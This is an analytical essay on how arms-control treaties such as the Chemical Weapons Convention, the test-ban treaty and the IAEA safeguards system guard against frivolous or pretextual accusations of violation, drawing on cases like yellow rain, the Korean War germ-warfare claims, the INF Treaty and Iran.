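# Institutional checks on frivolous or pretextual accusations of treaty violation

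## What makes an accusation frivolous, abusive or pretextual

Arms-control treaties limit or ban weapons, and many let their members complain when another member seems to cheat. The state that alleges a breach is the accuser, or the requesting state when it asks for an inspection. The state it accuses is the accused, or the inspected state once inspectors are on their way. Some accusations are right, but others are careless or serve a purpose that has little to do with the treaty, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell the difference.

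A suspicion usually begins with the accuser's own sources. Governments watch one another with satellites, seismic stations and other monitoring tools of their own, known as national technical means, and also with agents and intercepted messages. An accuser is relying on secret evidence if it will not show this material in full to the accused or to the body that has to decide. The accuser can make its accusation publicly in a speech or report, which needs nobody's permission, or it can use the treaty's own procedure.

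Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, sets out one of the fuller procedures for handling doubts about compliance. A state that doubts another's compliance can ask it to explain, and the accused state has ten days to answer. The accuser can also go through the Executive Council, a committee of member states, which forwards the question and may have the treaty organisation's Director-General assemble experts to examine the data. If the doubt is unresolved after 60 days, the accuser can ask for a special session of all the parties. Whether or not it has taken these steps, it can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspectors belong to the technical secretariat, the organisation's permanent expert staff, and are responsible to the organisation rather than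 to any one state. Managed access rules let the inspected state protect unrelated secrets while still addressing the concern.

Other states may be able to vote on an inspection before the inspectors set out. Under a blocking vote ("red light" in the literature), the inspection goes ahead unless enough council members vote to stop it, while under an authorising vote ("green light") it goes ahead only if enough of them vote for it. A body of states can also make a collective finding, a formal decision that a party is in breach. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, the secretariat supplies the technical assessment and a Board of Governors, made up of states, makes the decision. Alvira notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the agency's agreements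 with states define "non-compliance". The UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, stands behind all these bodies. Roberts (2001) thought that the major powers' capacity to enforce such treaties was becoming essential to their special status in the UN.

Any procedure of this kind is open to misuse, which is hard to prevent by design because states request inspections when they lack proof. A treaty that required proof first would defeat the purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires only a "concern". Experts at a workshop recorded in Tucker (2002), *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that the treaty sets no standard of evidence and that the accuser need not reveal its sources. This low threshold lets an honest state with incomplete evidence request an inspection, but it also lets a dishonest state with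 no evidence do so.

### Definitions, and three separate questions

A frivolous accusation has no serious factual or legal basis, whatever the motive. An abusive accusation uses a treaty right for a purpose the right was not meant to serve, such as harassment or spying. A pretextual accusation, which may be true or false, is made to justify an action that the accuser wants for other reasons. An honestly mistaken accusation is false, but the accuser believes it and has some real basis for that belief.

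The labels overlap. A state that floods a rival with groundless requests, for example, is being both frivolous and abusive. Whether an accusation is frivolous depends on the evidence the accuser had when making it, so a wild guess remains frivolous even if inspectors later find evidence of a violation.

Arguments about particular cases tend to confuse whether the claim is true, whether the accuser believes it, and whether the accuser would have acted the same way without it. Inspectors can often help with the first question, because it concerns the conduct of the accused. The second concerns a government's state of mind, and the third concerns what that government would have done in circumstances that did not arise. People too readily infer that a false accusation is a lie or that a true one is justified.

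### True breaches with other motives

The usual example of a pretextual accusation is a real breach cited to justify a war already planned. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, experts convened by the UN's chief weapons inspector unanimously found that one type of Iraqi missile could exceed its permitted range (UN News, 2003), and Iraq had begun to destroy the missiles (DW, *Iraq Complies with U.N. by Destroying Missiles*, 2003). A government already set on war could cite such a breach accurately, so the accuracy of the accusation would not show whether the breach was the government's reason for war.

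The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how hard the third question can be. In the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to *RIP INF*, an analysis from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Russia later developed and deployed one, the 9M729, and denied it. Russia also made three counter-charges against the United States. The analysis says one may have some merit but finds no basis for the other two, which would make those two frivolous.

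President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty because of the Russian breach. But his national security adviser, John Bolton, had wanted to leave for years. In 2011 he and DeSutter wrote in *A Cold War Missile Treaty That's Doing Us Harm* that the treaty "has far outlived its usefulness". The Arms Control Association, in *Trump's Counterproductive Decision to "Terminate" the INF Treaty*, notes that Bolton's argument then was about China, which the treaty did not bind, and that he made it well before concerns about Russia surfaced. Trump also cited China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Trashes Another Treaty*, some officials suggested that this complaint was becoming more important than Russian cheating.

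*The INF Treaty* (2019), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, disputes the charge of pretext, arguing that the treaty was already moribund when Trump took office and that the Obama administration had made the same accusation. This is a fair point about whether the accusation was true, but it helps less with the third question, because the Obama administration made the accusation and stayed in the treaty. A motive that predates the breach is about the best evidence of pretext an outsider can get, but here it shows only that one senior adviser would have withdrawn anyway. It remains unclear whether the president would have.

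### Yellow rain: a false claim that began in good faith

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its Vietnamese and Laotian allies, who were supposedly using them against resistance fighters in Laos and Cambodia. If he was right, the Soviet Union had broken the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the 1972 convention against biological and toxin weapons.

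The accusation was not frivolous. Refugees described a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people sick, and handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes, a family of mould toxins, in some of the samples. Two official reports listed about 400 attacks.

*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes the findings that discredited the case. In January 1982 a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen, as were all of the hundred or more samples that laboratories in several countries later examined. US officials replied that the enemy had added the pollen on purpose, to help the poison lodge in the lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in the region and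 that no two spots had the same mixture, which would not be expected of a manufactured weapon. The grains in one well-known sample were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. In March 1984 Meselson and two bee experts stood in Thailand under a swarm of wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, that covered an acre or more with yellow droppings just like the refugees' samples.

The toxin results also went unconfirmed. The US Army's own laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples, and British, Swedish and French laboratories also found none. The early interviewers asked leading questions, and their interpreters picked only refugees who claimed to have seen an attack.

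*The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker 2001) treats toxin use as an unsolved mystery. It reports a US Navy finding that trichothecenes vanish from leaves in less than a week, which might explain the later negative tests. It also notes that the reported attacks matched independent intelligence on military operations surprisingly well. But the Navy finding also casts doubt on the highest toxin reading, which came from a sample that reached the Minnesota laboratory seven months after the alleged attack. Decay of the toxin also would not explain the bee-digested pollen. The bee explanation of the yellow samples looks very strong, but it is harder to rule out that some other chemical was in use.

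Many of the accusers probably believed the accusation in 1981. The Carter administration had protested to Moscow over the refugee reports as early as 1979, which counts against the theory that the Reagan administration invented the accusation to justify new US chemical weapons. Some twenty years later, Tucker found that three of the analysts still defended their conclusion. However, a former CIA division chief testified in 1991 that the agency had distorted the evidence for political reasons.

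An accusation can start as an honest mistake and stop being one as contrary evidence reaches the accuser. In the yellow rain case, a joint State and Defense Department team spent two years re-interviewing refugees, and in November 1985 it cabled Washington that the information was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government never acknowledged this publicly. According to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987), the president's 1987 report to Congress on Soviet non-compliance repeated the charge.

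### Fabrication, and the wish to see inside

The Korean War produced a claim of the opposite kind. In February 1952 North Korea charged that American aircraft had dropped insects infected with plague and cholera, and China soon claimed that 448 aircraft had spread germs over its northeast. (The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, so strictly it was accused of outlawed warfare, not of breaking a treaty it had joined.) *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) describes how both governments refused repeated offers of investigation from the World Health Organization and the Red Cross and hosted delegations from Soviet front organisations instead. According to War on the Rocks (2022), one aim was to embarrass the United States and perhaps restrain its bombing.

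Soviet documents published in 1998 give an inside account of the fraud. According to a Wilson Center summary, one Soviet general told Moscow how North Korea had created false plague regions, with Soviet advisers leading the effort. Molotov (1953), in his *Memorandum to Members of the Presidium*, wrote of an "intentionally false statement" from the Chinese. In the *Resolution of the Presidium of the USSR Council of Ministers* (1953), in the Wilson Center's archive, the Soviet leadership called the accusations "fictitious", claimed that others had misled it, and promised to punish the Soviet officials who had helped fabricate proof. So some officials apparently forged the evidence while others in the same government could claim to have believed it.

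Endicott and Hagerman (1998) object in *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents'* that these documents, even if genuine, cannot by themselves prove fraud. Leitenberg has since added other documents that he takes to authenticate them, as well as the memoir of the Chinese army's wartime health director, who called the whole affair a "false alarm". This evidence and the refusal to admit outside investigators make a strong case for fabrication.

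The closest example of a request made only to see inside a rival's facility comes from an exercise. In a British mock challenge inspection, described in the proceedings that Tucker edited in 2002, the person playing the requesting state's observer was assigned to collect intelligence and given a list of things to find out. The team playing the inspected state confined him to a small room throughout. He called a press conference and declared that the inspected state was hiding essential information. A request like this could be a pretext even if the original suspicion were true, since a real doubt about compliance would make excellent cover for spying. The episode also suggests that such requests are hard to resist because a state protecting legitimate secrets can look very like one concealing a violation.

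### Why treaties rarely test motive

A council cannot observe a government's motives. If any evidence can establish them, it is internal papers, which came out 45 years late in the Korean case and only through freedom-of-information requests in the American one. Both cases also show that people within the same government can have different motives.

Treaties use indirect tests for an accuser's purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to refrain from "unfounded" inspection requests and lets its Executive Council stop one that is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Most of these words concern the request's grounds and subject. "Abusive" suggests an improper purpose, but the council has to infer that purpose from the file and the circumstances.

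Proxy tests for bad faith catch careless accusers but can miss a pretextual charge that has been carefully prepared. A pretextual charge about the Russian missile would have passed easily, because the breach was real. The Korean War charge came with photographs and microscope slides, and might have looked better founded than many honest suspicions. An honest state whose only evidence comes from a spy it cannot expose could seem to have a weaker case than either of these.

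### What each barrier costs

Every barrier to a bad accusation also delays or deters a good one. A duty to consult first gives the accused a chance to clear up a misunderstanding, but the experts at Tucker's 2002 workshop warned that it also tips off a violator, who can then remove the evidence. A council that asks for details can judge the request better, but it is also likely to leak them, and the accuser may stay silent rather than lose a source. Social disapproval also deters both kinds of accusation. Bolton, then a US under secretary of state, complained in 2002 that some governments treated a challenge inspection as tantamount to "an abuse of political power", a reputation that would make any state hesitate to request one.

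The yellow rain affair left a lasting disagreement over whether it is more dangerous to accuse on weak evidence or to wait too long for proof. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official whom Tucker quotes, argued that waiting for incontrovertible proof would have endangered thousands of lives, and that rigid standards would leave future violations unpunished. Meselson and Robinson reply that careless accusations damage the credibility of later investigations, including those into actual use of the weapons. Both dangers are real, and the parties to a treaty have to accept some risk of each.

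The loss of well-founded accusations is harder to measure. By mid-2002, five years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had made a request for a challenge inspection, abusive or otherwise, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty and Cuba had accused the United States. Nobody can tell from that record how many well-founded requests governments considered and then dropped.

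## Votes that stop or permit an inspection

By 2002, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) had requested a challenge inspection, although any member could have done so based on a "concern". One possible reason is that a council vote can prevent a requested inspection. The CWC lets its council vote to block an inspection, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which states finished negotiating in 1996, requires a council vote to authorise one.

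### A challenge inspection, step by step

An accuser can request a challenge inspection without first using the ten-day clarification procedure. Article IX of the CWC, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, provides only that states "should" try to settle a doubt by consultation whenever possible. The experts at Tucker's 2002 workshop read "should" as advice and "shall", which the article uses elsewhere, as a legal duty. Developing countries have still argued that clarification must come first and that an inspection is a last resort. Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer who wrote the chapter on challenge inspections in Thakur and Haru (2006), *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, thinks the developed countries are right that clarification is optional, though he sees some legitimacy in the other view.

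The accuser sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must give the country to be inspected, the inspectors' point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer the accuser would like to send. It must also specify the relevant provisions, describe the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach, and include "all appropriate information" on which the concern rests. The word "appropriate" seems to let a government withhold whatever would expose a source. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and helps the accuser supply anything missing, but Article IX gives the Director-General no power to reject a complete request because the evidence looks weak.

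The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. That requires three quarters of all its members to agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Preparations continue in the meantime, and the accused learns of the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive.

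The council has twelve hours to stop an inspection, which is very little time for a committee of governments. In the hypothetical case discussed at Tucker's workshop, the United States submits its request at 7:45 on a Monday morning, the council meets at one in the afternoon, and its power to stop the inspection runs out at 7:45 that evening. The experts pointed out that many of the council's diplomats worked in Brussels rather than The Hague, where the council meets, and might not get instructions from their capitals in time. If the council fails to meet, the inspection goes ahead.

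The process slows once the inspectors arrive, because they first negotiate the site's boundary with the accused. The accused can propose a different boundary from the one in the request, and its proposal becomes final if the two sides cannot agree. But within 108 hours of the team's arrival, it must still give some access inside the area the accuser requested. Including the 12 hours' notice, the accused has up to five days to prepare.

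During this time the inspectors can watch the exits, check departing vehicles, and take air and soil samples in a 50-metre-wide strip outside the boundary. But until they reach the site, the accused monitors its own exits, which Asada calls meaningless if the accused intends to hide evidence. The inspectors also may not search private cars, so someone could drive away with incriminating papers. The inspection itself can last up to 84 hours. The council then reviews the team's report, including whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

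### An inspection under the nuclear-test ban

The CTBT would prohibit all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, so its inspection rules, set out in Article IV, have not taken effect. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the text in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*.

Under the CTBT, too, an accuser can first ask for an explanation, and the accused has 48 hours to give one. An inspection request must rest on data from the treaty's International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, on technical information from the accuser's own national technical means, or on both. A spy's report could not support such a request by itself, though it might support one under the CWC. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, point out that the accuser must also report the result of any attempt at clarification,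 or explain why it made none.

The Director-General passes the request to the accused within six hours and asks for an explanation, which the accused must supply within 72 hours. The council has to decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If everyone uses the full time allowed, its members have about 18 hours to study the explanation. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members vote for it. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion but not vote. If the council approves, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

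The council would have further chances to vote during the inspection. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and they then continue unless a majority of all members (26) votes within 72 hours to end the inspection. Drilling for samples needs 26 votes in favour, as does extending the inspection beyond the normal limit of 60 days, by up to 70 more. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two thirds of the members (34) object. Unless the inspectors recommend stopping, the accuser faces its hardest vote at the start, when the council has the least information.

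### How abstentions count

Stopping an inspection under the CWC takes the votes of at least three quarters of the council's 41 members, which means 31 votes. That number does not fall when the accuser or the accused cannot vote, because the treaty counts all members and not just those present. The CTBT also sets a fixed number, requiring 30 votes to permit an inspection.

| Which parties sit on the council | CWC: votes needed to stop the inspection | CWC: members who can save it by not voting to stop it | CTBT: votes needed to approve the inspection | CTBT: members who can defeat it by not voting for it |
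|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither accuser nor accused | 31 of 41 | 11 | 30 of 51 | 22 |
| One of them | 31 of 40 | 10 | 30 of 50 | 21 |
| Both | 31 of 39 | 9 | 30 of 49 | 20 |

Suppose both parties sit on the council. Under the CWC, an inspection would go ahead even if 30 members voted that the request was abusive and nine stayed away. Under the CTBT, an inspection would not go ahead even if 29 members voted for it, 20 abstained and none voted against.

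A member that abstains or is absent therefore helps the accuser under the CWC and the accused under the CTBT. Governments stay silent for many reasons, such as not wanting to offend either side or receiving their instructions late. Chalmers and Wingo add that states differ in their ability to analyse monitoring data, and that some may not trust, or even understand, evidence from another state's satellites. A government that cannot tell whether a seismic signal came from a bomb would naturally abstain, which under the CTBT has the same effect as voting against the inspection.

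A blocking vote that needs 31 members can stop only an accusation that nearly everyone on the council finds outrageous, so it would let most frivolous ones through. An authorising vote would stop far more bad accusations, but it would also stop good ones whenever the accused had 20 allies on the council or 20 members preferred not to get involved.

### Why negotiators chose different rules

The argument for the blocking vote in the CWC is about deterrence. Asada argues that challenge inspections deter cheating only if a violator has to expect one at any time, at any site. A government that knew beforehand that it had enough friends on the council would have little to fear. He adds that the council has to consider whether the request is frivolous or abusive, so an accuser that lacks proof does not have to win an argument about proof. He concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost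 automatically.

According to Chalmers and Wingo, the CTBT's negotiators considered the CWC a "useful model to follow", but several wanted more protection against bad requests. Israel, India and Pakistan were among the states that wanted clarification to be compulsory before the council considered an inspection. Some delegations argued that information from national technical means should not count, a rule that would have most hurt the few countries with good satellites. Others wanted independent experts to evaluate the accuser's evidence before the council took it up. The opposing delegations worried about delay, because inspectors would be looking for signs that fade soon after a test.

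In the final text, accusers kept the right to use national technical means and to skip clarification if they could explain why. Perhaps in return, they must win a vote to get an inspection. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that the nuclear powers were settling important verification questions among themselves by 1996. The threshold of 30 votes was a late compromise between a simple majority (26) and the two-thirds majority (34) that China preferred.

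Two practical differences between the treaties probably also made an authorising vote easier to accept for the CTBT. The first is that the CTBT's monitoring data go to every member, so the council would have evidence besides the accuser's word. Chalmers and Wingo cite a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a state would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive to be 90 per cent confident of evading the seismic network. No comparable network exists for chemical weapons, and suspicions about them often start with intelligence that only one or two governments hold. The second is that a CTBT inspection could place a greater burden on the accused, since it could last 130 days and involve drilling, while a CWC inspection lasts three and a half days.

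The academy was not sure that the authorising vote would work. It conceded that the council might demand so much evidence that no inspection would ever take place.

In 2001, negotiators tried to combine the two rules in a draft protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention a system of inspections. The draft broadly kept a blocking vote for field investigations, in which inspectors would look into a suspected attack or outbreak, and required an authorising vote before they could enter a particular facility. This division makes some sense, because traces of an attack disappear quickly and the state asking for help may be the victim, while a request to enter a laboratory could easily be an attempt to see a competitor's work. The draft also included a milder "clarification visit", which Asada describes as filling the gap between routine visits and investigations that amount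 to an accusation. The negotiations failed, so neither rule was tested.

### Managed access

Under the CWC, an accused state has to expect inspectors even if the request is a bad one. States with military and commercial secrets could accept this because they keep much of the control over what the inspectors see. Asada treats this control and the five-day delay as concessions made in exchange for an inspection that nobody can refuse.

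The inspectors and the accused negotiate how much access each building requires. The accused may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may also insist on random selection, in which the inspectors choose a number or percentage of the buildings and see only those. If it hides something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the hidden thing is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

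Britain tested these rules in trial inspections at its own government sites. John Walker, a British official who summarised the results for Tucker's workshop, reported that the owners of even the most sensitive buildings could allow some kind of access if they prepared it carefully. The trials also showed how easily inspectors can misread their hosts. When site staff were too helpful, the inspectors began to suspect that someone was leading them away from something.

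A managed inspection can still find evidence, at least of chemical production. According to an expert whom Asada cites, modern instruments can detect traces of a chemical agent in the vessels used to make it, even after thorough cleaning. If that is right, the inspectors' access to the vessels matters most. A state would have a better chance of concealing documents or empty shells within five days.

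The United States insisted on another limit during the negotiations. The accused state must allow the greatest degree of access it can while "taking into account" its own constitution. The US constitution protects private owners from unreasonable searches, so the American authorities would need a warrant for any plant whose owner refused to let inspectors in. If no warrant came in time, the United States could give less access without breaking the treaty. The CWC forbids states to use this clause to hide a violation, but Asada doubts how well this ban would work in practice.

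The CTBT also provides for managed access, so the practice does not depend on the voting rule. But it matters more under the CWC, where the council's vote can do little to keep out an accuser that wants to spy. The accused has to rely on covering sensitive equipment, locking its computers and using its right to refuse the accuser's observer.

### Why nobody has asked

Gade, a former chief inspector at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the CWC, reported in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (2013) that no state had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 16 years. No request appears to have followed since. Chalmers and Wingo describe several chemical weapons accusations up to 2024, some of them very serious, and the accusers chose another route each time. The CTBT has no record of inspections because it is not yet in force and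 will not be until 44 named states have ratified it, according to CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*. Its provisional secretariat has only been able to practise, with two large field exercises by 2024 and a third due in 2025.

Gade credits the lack of requests to mutual trust among the CWC's members. This is hard to believe, since the members have accused one another openly and often. At the treaty's first review conference in 2003, for example, the United States said it believed Iran already had stockpiles of blister, blood and choking agents. It also named Sudan as a concern, but it did not request an inspection of either country.

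A government might hold back from requesting an inspection because it fears that the inspectors would find nothing. Asada argues that the public would take such a result as proof of innocence, making it harder for a country such as the United States to justify acting alone against the suspect. As evidence, he notes that in the negotiations the United States strongly opposed letting the council or the conference of all members determine whether a violation had taken place. The fear is realistic, since Tucker's workshop also thought it unlikely that inspectors would find anything as clear as filled munitions. But the American position in the negotiations shows only that the United States did not want other states to have the final word, not that this fear stopped any particular request.

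Retaliation is another explanation, and it has some support. When the United States accused Iran in 2003, Iran replied that the United States was itself violating the CWC, in part through its national law. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the CWC gives no such right. If Iran had requested an inspection in the United States, the president could therefore have been forced to either admit the inspectors or break the treaty. This explains American caution well, but it is a weaker explanation for states that have no secret weapons laboratories to protect.

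There is less evidence that governments fear exposing their sources. The accuser has to give some explanation of its concern, and the accused might work out from that explanation how the accuser knew. The workshop's experts suggested relying on press reports and other open sources where possible because of the risk of leaks from the council. But Asada mentions the fear of exposure only as a possible concern and does not identify a request that a government dropped because of it.

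The best-supported explanation is that governments had easier ways to pursue their suspicions. Britain told the 2003 conference that it had raised doubts with several other members informally and in confidence. Some had answered in writing or corrected their declarations, and some had invited British officials to visit a site. Britain added that if a concern was serious and urgent enough, it would request a challenge inspection without waiting for consultations.

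Such a concern arose in 2018, when someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England with the nerve agent Novichok. Britain questioned Russia through diplomatic channels, asked the OPCW to confirm what the poison was, and joined other states in imposing sanctions and expelling diplomats. Chalmers and Wingo note that Britain did not formally use Article IX. When the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with Novichok in 2020, 45 states did use Article IX, but only to ask Russia for explanations. Russia disputed the poisoning and sent questions of its own.

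These cases also show a limit of the inspection itself, since an accuser has to name a site. A poisoning is strong evidence that someone has made a nerve agent, but it does not show where it was made. A challenge inspection in such a case might well have found nothing, which is the result that Asada describes, so the explanations overlap.

Disuse has also become a reason not to request a challenge inspection, because the first state to do so would look aggressive merely for being first. By 2002 the OPCW had carried out hundreds of routine inspections, but Tucker's experts thought the challenge inspection could no longer be called a normal part of the system. They would have liked one or two a year. Britain also wanted frequent use, because it thought regular inspections deter better. India objected to the idea that "entering another's house should be a casual, routine, repetitive activity"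 and warned that frequent use would invite abuse.

None of these explanations involves the vote. Neither Asada nor the workshop suggests that a government decided against requesting an inspection because it expected the council to block it, and a government would have had little reason to expect that, since blocking takes 31 votes. As far as anyone can tell, the blocking vote has neither stopped an abusive request nor discouraged a well-founded one.

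Some proposals would make inspections politically easier by separating them from accusations. In 1989 Britain suggested "ad hoc" inspections that would not imply any breach, but developing countries thought them too much like challenge inspections and did not want more visits to their factories. In 2000 South Africa proposed a purely technical inspection, halfway between a routine inspection and a challenge inspection. Europe has a precedent in a 1986 agreement on military transparency, which let a state request an inspection if it doubted another's compliance and gave its reasons. The 1994 version dropped both conditions, which Asada thinks was probably because the requests had become routine. He suggests that two friendly states could start the practice under the CWC, with one requesting an inspection of the other over some technical question. He admits that others might see such a request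 as irregular, if not abusive.

### Could a bloc capture the vote?

A bloc could use its votes to shield a violator or to help one of its members harass a rival, and the number of votes it would need depends on the rule. If both parties sit on the CWC council, stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, so nine members can let a bad request proceed by not voting to stop it. On the CTBT council, an inspection needs 30 votes in favor, so 20 members can shield the accused by not voting for it.

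In 2002, the United States, Canada and Western European countries held ten of the 41 seats on the CWC council, according to the list from Tucker's workshop. If the United States had requested an inspection in Iran, which also had a seat, the other nine Western members could have guaranteed that it went ahead, even if every remaining member had thought the request abusive. Any nine members could have done the same for any accuser.

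Cuba's complaint against the United States, which concerned the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, is a harder test. Both countries were on the council in 2002. Asada considers what would happen if Cuba requested an inspection of the base. He finds that the United States would have to accept it and that Cuba, as the host, would have to help the inspectors, which he expects it would be delighted to do. If Cuba had made the request purely to harass, the United States might have counted on 15 votes to block it, from the nine other Western members, Japan, South Korea, and the four Eastern European members other than Russia. It would have needed 16 more within 12 hours from the remaining 24 members, who included China, Russia, Iran, India and Sudan. The workshop thought it extremely unlikely that any vote to block an inspection would succeed.

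The seats on the CTBT council would be divided by region, with ten for Africa, ten for North America and Western Europe, nine for Latin America and the Caribbean, eight for South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East, and seven each for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and South Asia. No region could decide a vote alone. Suppose a Western state accused a Middle Eastern one, and both had seats on the council. If all the other Western members supported the inspection, along with everyone from Eastern Europe and the Far Eastern group, there would be 24 votes, six short of the 30 needed. Russia and China belong to those two groups and might well refuse. The accuser would have to persuade governments in Africa, Latin America or the accused's own region, and the accused could lobby the same governments merely to abstain.

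These calculations assume that regions and alliances vote together, which they may not. Asada found a deep division between developed and developing countries over how often states should use challenge inspections, but a state's opinion on that question does not determine its vote on a particular request. The Navalny case may be a better guide to what governments do when they have to take sides. Although the OPCW had confirmed the poison and the request was only for explanations, the 45 states that made it were less than a quarter of the treaty's members. Some of the others may have agreed privately, since signing a public demand is a bigger step than voting in a council. But if most governments also abstained in a vote on an inspection, an authorising rule would protect the accused without any bloc having to organise, and a blocking rule would let the inspection proceed.

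## Findings of breach by a collective body

Deciding whether inspectors' findings amount to a breach is a separate step from authorizing an inspection. At the IAEA, governments vote on whether there was a breach. The agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites routinely under safeguards agreements, in which states accept checks on their nuclear material.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

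Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty of 1956, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board must call on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for materials and equipment back.

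According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the IAEA Board can take the steps that follow a finding of non-compliance one at a time or all together. The Statute requires the Board to report to the UN Security Council but sets no deadline. In Iran's case, the Board has twice voted on a finding and then voted on the report months later. The interval lets governments threaten the accused state with a report, and it makes reporting a political choice even though the Statute requires it.

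A finding needs a simple majority of the members "present and voting", as long as two thirds of the Board (24 members) attend. Abstentions do not count as votes, so abstaining helps neither side, unlike under the CWC or the CTBT. In theory, one member could adopt a finding alone if the other 23 present abstained. A member that owes two years' contributions normally loses its vote.

The Board has never agreed on a definition of "non-compliance", presumably, Alvira suggests, to leave itself room for unusual cases. An agency glossary with no legal force defines the term as a state's violation of its safeguards agreement, which could cover anything from late paperwork to a hidden enrichment plant. By 2022 the Board had found non-compliance in only six cases. Alvira warns that outsiders can mistake a finding for proof of a secret weapons programme, though the agency does not have to establish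 that one exists.

Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement provides a separate ground for going to the Security Council. The Board can act if the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, even if Iran is not to blame for why it cannot verify this.

### The case for deciding together

A government looking for a pretext can make an accusation on its own, but it must persuade other governments to obtain a collective finding. Many of them gain nothing from the war or sanctions it has in mind, so a baseless accusation should fail.

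If each of five members of a collective body would accept a bad accusation 30 per cent of the time, and they judge separately, a majority will accept it only about 16 per cent of the time. The risk keeps falling as the group grows, but it returns to 30 per cent if all the members copy the same ally.

The argument therefore assumes that members judge independently and on the evidence, not according to their alliances. It also assumes that a finding limits what states do next. A careful vote protects the accused much less if a state can attack without a finding, or can cite a sound finding to justify an action the finding does not support.

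### Iran in 2005 and 2006

In November 2003 the IAEA's Director General reported that Iran had hidden enrichment and other nuclear work from inspectors for many years. The Board did not find non-compliance then, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment, and the Board wanted to give the talks time. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. It cited the failures in the 2003 report, so the timing of the finding reflected the change in diplomacy rather than new evidence.

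On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China, which had abstained the previous September, voted in favour. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran did not, passed a succession of sanctions resolutions. The major powers chose this response to the finding together.

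Some members may have voted for reasons other than the evidence. In January 2006 the American ambassador to India, David Mulford, said publicly that the nuclear agreement India wanted with the United States would probably fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India voted for the report. It may have thought the evidence justified that vote anyway, but the pressure makes it hard to treat its vote as an independent judgment.

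### The finding of June 2025

By 2025 the agency had spent about six years asking Iran about uranium traces at sites it had never declared as nuclear. Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified one of them in 2018 as a secret nuclear warehouse. Iran denied it, but inspectors detected uranium there the following year. Inspectors had therefore corroborated a rival's accusation, at least in part, well before the Board voted.

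The Board gave its grounds in a resolution of 12 June 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Drawing on the Director General's latest report, it noted that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three sites, which had been part of an organised programme that ran until the early 2000s. From 2009 to 2018 Iran had stored unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both at the warehouse, and the agency did not know where these had gone. Some uranium from metal-making experiments in 1995–2000 was also unaccounted for. The Board added that Iran had cleaned up sites, given explanations that were not technically credible, and refused to supply early design information on new facilities.

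The Board concluded that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It postponed its report to the council and expressed support for the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

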